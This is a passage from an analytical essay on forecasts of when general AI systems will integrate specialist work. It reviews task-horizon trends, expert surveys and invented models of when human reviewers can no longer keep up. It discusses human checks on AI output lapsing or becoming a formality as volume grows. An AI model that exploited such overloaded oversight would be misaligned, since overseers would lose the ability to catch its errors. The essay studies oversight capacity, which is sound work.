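which gives the spring of 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, the wait would be 44 months. If it were 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, the wait would be 13. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date. But he supplied the guesses for all three, and the group concedes that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

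Task length is an imperfect guide to how well AI systems can integrate specialist work. METR measures a task by the time one skilled person needs to do it, but the argument for general integrators starts from problems that no one person knows enough to solve. If researchers timed a team instead, the total would include meetings and misunderstandings, so a slow team would make the problem look harder than it is.

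Long tasks can also be narrow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years to decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its author nevertheless puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 percent. He evidently considers success on long, well-specified programming tasks weak evidence that AI can do research that needs judgement.

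Short tasks can also span several fields. Suppose a flood plan takes a hydrologist, an engineer and an economist 12 hours each. Each part is within a 12-hour horizon, but if a system gets each one right half the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right one time in eight, and it still has to make them agree. Horizons do measure some skills that integrators need, because a system on a long task has to remember what it has done and notice when a later step conflicts with an earlier one. A test of integration would vary the number of fields while holding the hours fixed.

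### The experts' much later dates

Forecasts from larger groups of experts are decades later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

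The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes the panel will agree before 2100, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) than to 50 percent.

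Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the definitions differ. The panel's AGI has to be good at every occupation, not just AI research. The panel also had to forecast when its members would agree that AGI had arrived, which might be well after it did.

But some of the gap comes from real disagreement about how fast AI is progressing, or from forecasters being slow to notice the pace. In the same survey, the median expert expected a model to reach an 80 percent time horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow from there to 8 hours in less than six months.

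The experts may be right to doubt that the trend will continue, or that horizons mean much outside software. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

### When reviewers run out of time

Another approach is to ask when people will stop being able to keep up. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company's reviewers can check 100 outputs from specialist systems each week, and the systems produce 10. If output doubles every 4 months, it reaches the limit when

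10 × 2^(t/4) = 100,

so t is 4 × log₂ 10, or about 13 months. If the reviewers also become more productive and their capacity doubles every 12 months, the limit arrives after about 20. The starting gap of ten to one looks comfortable, but most of it disappears in the last few doublings. A year in, with fixed capacity, the reviewers are already 80 percent busy.

| Assumption | Months until the limit |
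|---|---|
| Review capacity stays at 100 a week | 13 |
| Capacity doubles every 12 months | 20 |
| Capacity doubles every 6 months | 40 |
| Capacity doubles every 4 months | never |
| Capacity stays fixed, but software clears nine outputs in ten | 27 |
| Capacity stays fixed, but every pair of outputs needs comparing | 2 |

The last two rows matter most for general integrators. A filter that clears nine in ten outputs doubles the time before reviewers are overloaded, and it may be quite a narrow program, such as Lean, which checks proofs. If reviewers must instead compare every output with every other, 10 outputs need 45 comparisons and 15 need 105, so the reviewers are overloaded within about two months. The pressure for a general system should appear soonest where results affect one another and no simple filter exists.

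The model treats all outputs as equally long and equally important, though a company would check the expensive decisions first and sample the rest. It also assumes that somebody wants all the output. Nobody has to read AlphaFold's 200 million structures, and a company with too many drug candidates can ask for fewer. Reviewers may make more mistakes as they get busier, so trouble could start well before the limit. A company that reaches the limit will be under pressure to respond, but the model doesn't predict how. The company might hire more people, buy a specialist filter, build a general integrator or let the checks become a formality.

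### Possible, worthwhile and unchecked

These forecasts do not distinguish between when a general system will be able to combine the work of specialist ones, when it will be worth paying for, and when people will stop checking its output. These dates could be years apart.

For some bounded problems, such as the nanobody designs, the first date has passed. Metaculus's questions are also about what is possible, because one public demonstration settles them, regardless of its cost or whether anyone buys the system.

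The Forecasting Research Institute's definition gets closer to the second date by including a price, but a system that costs five times as much as a person would find few customers unless it were also much faster or better. A cheap system could be worth buying even if it fell far short of the panel's standard. Whether a general system is the cheapest option also depends on the specialists it competes with. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* argues that a generalist may eventually be able to imitate a specialist, but that buyers care about efficiency. Its example is a chess engine, in which every part exists to play chess well.

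An invented example shows how far apart the second and third dates can be. A team of experts charges $10,000 to combine several specialist reports into a plan. A general system does it for $1,000, and an expert can check the result for $3,000. If the plan is bad, she always notices, and the company hires the team after all. With p as the chance that the plan is good, the expected cost is

4,000 + (1 − p) × 10,000,

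which is less than $10,000 once p is above 40 percent. So the system pays for itself even though it may fail more often than it succeeds.

Now suppose that acting on a bad plan would cost $310,000. Without the check, the expected cost is

1,000 + (1 − p) × 310,000,

and skipping the check saves money only when p is above 99 percent. If the system's failure rate halves every six months, it takes about three years to get from the first threshold to the second. If a bad plan would cost only $16,000, skipping the check would save money at a p of just 50 percent, and the two dates would be less than two months apart.

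None of the forecasts here gives the third date. The forecast for OpenAI's automated researcher comes nearest, since Pachocki described the system as working autonomously, but a laboratory could let it run a whole project and still have people read the conclusions. The law, or a company's fear of being sued, may keep a check in place after it has stopped saving money. According to Antena 3, Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian that the real world's "enormous inertia" would delay wider change. People may also in effect stop checking long before it is sensible, if tired reviewers start approving everything while the system is still wrong one time in ten.

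A forecasting site could ask a separate question about each date. The first might be when a general model with specialist tools will produce plans that independent experts prefer to a human team's, across problems from at least five pairs of fields. The second could be when a tenth of large drug companies will pay for such a system out of their ordinary research budgets. The third date needs a narrower question, perhaps the year in which an insurer first covers a hospital that acts on an integrated recommendation no doctor has read.
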